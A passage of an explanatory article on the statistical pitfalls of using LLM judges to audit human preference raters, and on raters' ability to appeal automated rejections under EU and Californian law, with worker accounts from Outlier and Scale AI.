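A company may try to save labels by auditing the judge on one model's answers and using the correction for others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. The correction he examines, called Rogan–Gladen, is:

true share = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of bad answers it rejects. The denominator, J, is 0 for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and 1 for a perfect judge.

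In the audit of 200, q₁ is 0.926, q₀ is 0.531 and J is 0.457, which again gives a corrected figure of 68%. Now suppose a second model is equally good, but the judge is biased toward its style and rejects only 40% of its bad answers, so it accepts 82.2% of the model's answers overall. If the company reuses the first model's audit, the corrected figure for the second model will be 77%, and it will wrongly appear nine points better.

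Fiedler found large differences of this kind on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Gemma 4's relation to Gemma 3 can't fully explain the gap, since J was also lower for Gemma 3's answers with the unrelated Mistral judge. In one comparison, reusing an audit produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. PPI++ avoids this by using separate trusted labels for each rated model, which requires more labels.

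The same problem arises when a company corrects raters' grades. In the running example, the honest rater agrees with the LLM on 65% of pairs and is right on 75%, while the copier agrees on 100% and is right on 80%. Agreement with the LLM therefore understates the honest rater's accuracy by 10 points and overstates the copier's by 20. If half the raters are copiers and the company applies the average correction to everyone, it subtracts five points from each grade. The honest rater then gets 60% and the copier 95%, and both grades are still 15 points off.

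Auditing each rater separately correctly puts the honest rater's accuracy at 75% and the copier's at 80%, so the copier still scores higher. The company can identify her by comparing the raters on the pairs the LLM got wrong. Among 100 audited pairs from each rater, the LLM is wrong on about 20. The honest rater gets about 15 of those right and the copier gets none. If the company can't afford to audit every rater, it can use repeats and peer prediction to choose some to audit, and pick others at random to find problems those methods miss.

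| Method | Carelessness | Copying an LLM | Shared errors | Honest minority views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Detects it after enough items | Detects it on items where that LLM is wrong | Detects them if the gold authors don't share them | Marks them wrong on questions of taste |
| Repeated pairs | Detects random answers | Misses it | Misses them | Accepts them if they are stable |
| Ordinary peer prediction | Detects it | Misses it | Rewards them | Penalises them |
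| Conditioned peer prediction | Detects it | Detects simple copying if the company has the right model | Rewards those that raters share but the LLM doesn't | Penalises them |
| Severity model | Flags some unusual scoring patterns | Misses it | Misses them | Adjusts for harshness, but not for different priorities |
| Blind third judge | Detects it in disputes | Misses it where the copied LLM is also the grader, unless the judge sees agreed pairs | Detects them if the judge sees agreed pairs and doesn't share the error | Records them if several judges vote |
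| Machine-free audit | Detects it with enough labels per rater | Detects it on the LLM's mistakes | Detects them if the auditors don't share them | Records them if several auditors vote |

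## Can a rater contest a machine's verdict?

A random audit can show how often a grader is wrong, but not why a rater disagreed with it. A rater who appeals a rejection tells the company which label she stands by and why. If an independent reviewer sides with her, the company has found an error that the grader's own scores would not have shown.

Few raters seem to have a working way to appeal. European Union law now requires one for much of the work people find through online platforms, but only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the rules into national law.

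### What a successful appeal reveals

A company can't work out a machine grader's error rate from appeals alone. Suppose a machine rejects 1,000 labels and 240 of those rejections are wrong, which is close to the rate in Toloka's test. Raters appeal 30% of the wrong rejections (72) and 5% of the justified ones (38), and a human reviewer decides every appeal correctly. The 72 successful appeals are 7% of rejections and 65% of appeals, but the true error rate is 24%. A blind check of 100 random rejections would usually estimate that rate to within about four percentage points.

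Appeals are better at showing what kind of mistake the grader makes. If 60 of the 72 successful appeals involve a rater who preferred the shorter answer, the company knows to check whether the grader favors longer ones. Appeals don't reveal bad labels that the grader accepted, because raters only appeal rejections.

The cost of appealing also affects which errors are discovered. A rater who earns $15 an hour and spends 20 minutes on an unpaid appeal gives up $5 of her time. The appeal is worth that much if it saves her account, but not if it only recovers a dollar for one preference label.

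The closest figures come from other platform work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If the clearances were correct, at least that share of the group was wrongly deactivated, and the true share may be higher because others may have given up without a review. The rate may be quite different for raters, because their work is harder to check than whether a driver completed a trip.

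### Who is left after the removals

When a company closes a rater's account, it also loses all of that rater's future labels. In a hypothetical group of 100 raters comparing cautious answers with more direct ones, 50 choose the cautious answer 80% of the time, 30 choose it 40% of the time, and 20 click at random. The 80 honest raters together choose the cautious answer 65% of the time.

The grader always picks the cautious answer, so a rater's rate of agreement with it is how often she picks that answer. The company removes the raters who agree with the grader least. Each rater's record matches her group's average.

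| Raters removed | Raters left | Cautious answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 who favour caution, 30 who favour directness, 20 random | 62% |
| Lowest 30 | 50 who favour caution, 20 random | 71% |
| Lowest 50 | 50 who favour caution | 80% |

The first cut removes every rater who favours directness and nobody who clicks at random, because random clickers agree with the grader 50% of the time and raters who honestly prefer directness agree only 40% of the time. The second cut removes the careless raters, but by then the measured preference is 15 points too high. Agreement with the grader has risen from 62% to 80%, which a company could easily mistake for an improvement in its raters. A reward model trained on the labels would learn a much larger gap between the two kinds of answer (1.39 instead of 0.49 under the Bradley–Terry formula).

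Appeals can repair some of this, provided the reviewer asks whether the rater read both answers and had a defensible reason, rather than whether the reviewer would have made the same choice. If 24 of the 30 raters return after the first cut, the share of cautious answers falls from 71% to 63%.

A company may also lose the people most likely to appeal. Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers* summarises the complaint of workers the firm represents in a lawsuit against Scale AI. The complaint alleges that people who raised concerns about pay or procedures were more likely to lose their work. If so, a low number of appeals may reflect fear rather than accurate grading.

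### What raters report

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a US report by the union's Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. A union survey may attract people with grievances, so the percentages describe these workers more reliably than they describe all American raters.

The report lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work. A rater can't show that she met a standard nobody has explained to her. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A grader that has only the finished label can't distinguish a careless rater from one who never learned the rule or ran out of time.

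Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth. Many worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contributors. One worker in India spent about three days comparing pairs of answers from two models. While the worker was waiting for some $20 to $30 in pay, Outlier emailed to allege a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker reports getting no money and no proper response to questions about this. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but didn't answer its specific questions.

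It's unclear whether a model, a simple rule or a person made that decision. Software clearly played a part in some other cases. Outlier times tasks on screen, and two workers on different continents confirmed that on some projects they earned nothing for a task that overran its extra time. This penalty is automatic, but it doesn't involve a machine assessing the work.

A teacher with a doctorate described something closer to machine grading. After the teacher spent two hours reworking a document, the system flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and faced zero pay when time ran out. An appeal could have shown whether the second problem existed.

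Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* reports that workers described having no way to challenge an automated system that controlled their work and income. The allegation comes from the workers' own lawyers, and it doesn't identify the system or how it reached its verdicts. The OpenAI contractors who lost their work for using AI are a different case, because people reviewed their work for signs of it. None of these accounts documents a company withholding pay because an LLM rejected a preference label.

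A human supervisor doesn't guarantee an answer either. The communications expert whom Bianet interviewed said team leaders rarely replied to questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some had "No DMs!" in their profile status. Raters also have trouble comparing their experiences. Outlier's contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that data workers mostly don't know one another. If a grader wrongly rejects the same kind of answer from 50 raters, each may know only about their own rejection.

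### The Scale AI settlement

The lawsuit behind Clarkson's summary ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the raters' complaints. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He alleged that Scale monitored contributors with screenshots, cut their pay when tasks took longer than it estimated, and wrongly classified them as independent contractors.

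The most detailed account of the outcome is *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by the employment law firm King & Siegel. Scale denied liability but agreed to a $12.5 million fund, and the court granted preliminary approval. The fund covers people who worked as contributors for Scale or its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The post is not a court record, and it doesn't report final approval.

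Bianet dates the agreement to April 2026 and lists psychological harm from disturbing content among the settled claims. Bianet probably confused two cases. King & Siegel describe a separate suit about disturbing prompts, and *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* identifies a federal case on psychological harm, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which six contractors filed in January 2025.

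The settlement doesn't show how often Scale's checks were wrong, and King & Siegel don't mention any new right to appeal. The settlement also doesn't resolve whether the raters were employees, which can determine their protections under California law.

### What EU law requires

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024. The directive is best known for its effect on delivery riders and drivers, but The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) explains that it may also apply to companies that provide services through a website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The directive's definition includes paid work done entirely online, so a data company that assigns rating tasks through a website and scores the raters automatically would very likely qualify.

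The main rules on automated management protect self-employed raters as well as employees, but only if they work in the EU. The rules could cover the Outlier raters in Portugal and Germany who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, but not the suspended worker in India.

The rules are strictest for closed accounts. In *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, Human Rights Watch (2026) describes them as a ban on firing by algorithm. The directive also requires a person to make any decision to suspend an account. A machine may still refuse to pay for a task, but the platform must then give written reasons and, if the rater asks for a review, reply within two weeks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that, on deadline day, the European Commission listed human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them among the directive's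 requirements.

However, a company can pay for a label and then delete it. The rater has lost no money, so she may have no right to a review unless the rejection lowers a score that affects her future work. The directive mainly protects workers, so a developer can't rely on it to find out which honest labels a grader removed.

A directive takes full effect only once member states write it into national law, and until then a rater generally can't enforce it against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported on 3 December that only four countries had met the deadline. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published work plans, and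 Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the directive. The Commission can now take late states to court, while employers' groups want it to rewrite some of the rules.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU rule that doesn't depend on this deadline, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions, with safeguards.

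Article 22 does not distinguish between employees and contractors. An automatic account closure would probably count as significant if the rater depended on the income. One rejected label probably wouldn't, though a long series of rejections that cut off her work might. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a machine's quality score could fall under Article 22 even if a manager formally closes the account, although that case was about credit, not rating work.

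### What Californian law covers

California's law of September 2026 concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. It might help raters whom data companies treat as contractors, depending on whom it counts as a worker and whether closing an account counts as firing. A rule limited to firing would not cover a rejected task, which isn't a firing in the ordinary sense.

If a right belongs only to employees, a rater may first have to prove that she is one. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition looks hard to meet for a company that sells labels, but Scale settled McKinney's case before a court ruled on it.

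California's Proposition 22 lets ride-share companies treat drivers as contractors but requires them to offer a way to appeal account deactivations. *Uber Bypasses California Employee Carve-Out Law, Suit Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a drivers' group sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had failed to do so. The rule doesn't cover raters, and the suit suggests that people can still disagree about whether a required appeals process exists.

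Some companies accept voluntary standards. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5 Who Powers AI?*, assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian data annotation company, against principles that include a right to appeal decisions made by AI systems. The company made 14 changes and scored six out of ten. The score also covers pay, contracts and safety, so it is weak evidence of how well raters can contest a machine's verdict.

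### The companies' case

Outlier defends its arrangement as flexible. Contributors choose when to work and which tasks to accept, and the company doesn't promise them any work. Some contractors value that freedom. But flexibility doesn't justify leaving finished work unpaid, and it doesn't help a developer find out whether a rejection was correct.

Cost is a better argument for fast automated checks. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on an appeal, the review costs $5, five times the price of a $1 preference label. When a rater disputes one label, the company would do better to pay her, set the label aside and have people review a random sample of such disputes. An account closure is worth reviewing individually, because $5 is little compared with the rater's lost income and the labels she might still have produced.

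There are also good reasons to keep some criteria secret. Gold items stop working once raters recognise them, a rater who knows exactly what a grader rewards can aim for that instead of using her own judgement, and customers' projects may be confidential. These are reasons to hide gold items, detection methods and customers' names, but a rater can't do the job without knowing what counts as a good answer.

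A company can tell a rater which guideline she broke and where, and it can stop using a gold item if the explanation reveals it. One drawback is that she might still learn something about the grader's habits from a series of such explanations. But if the company can't name any guideline she broke, it has little basis for calling her choice an error.
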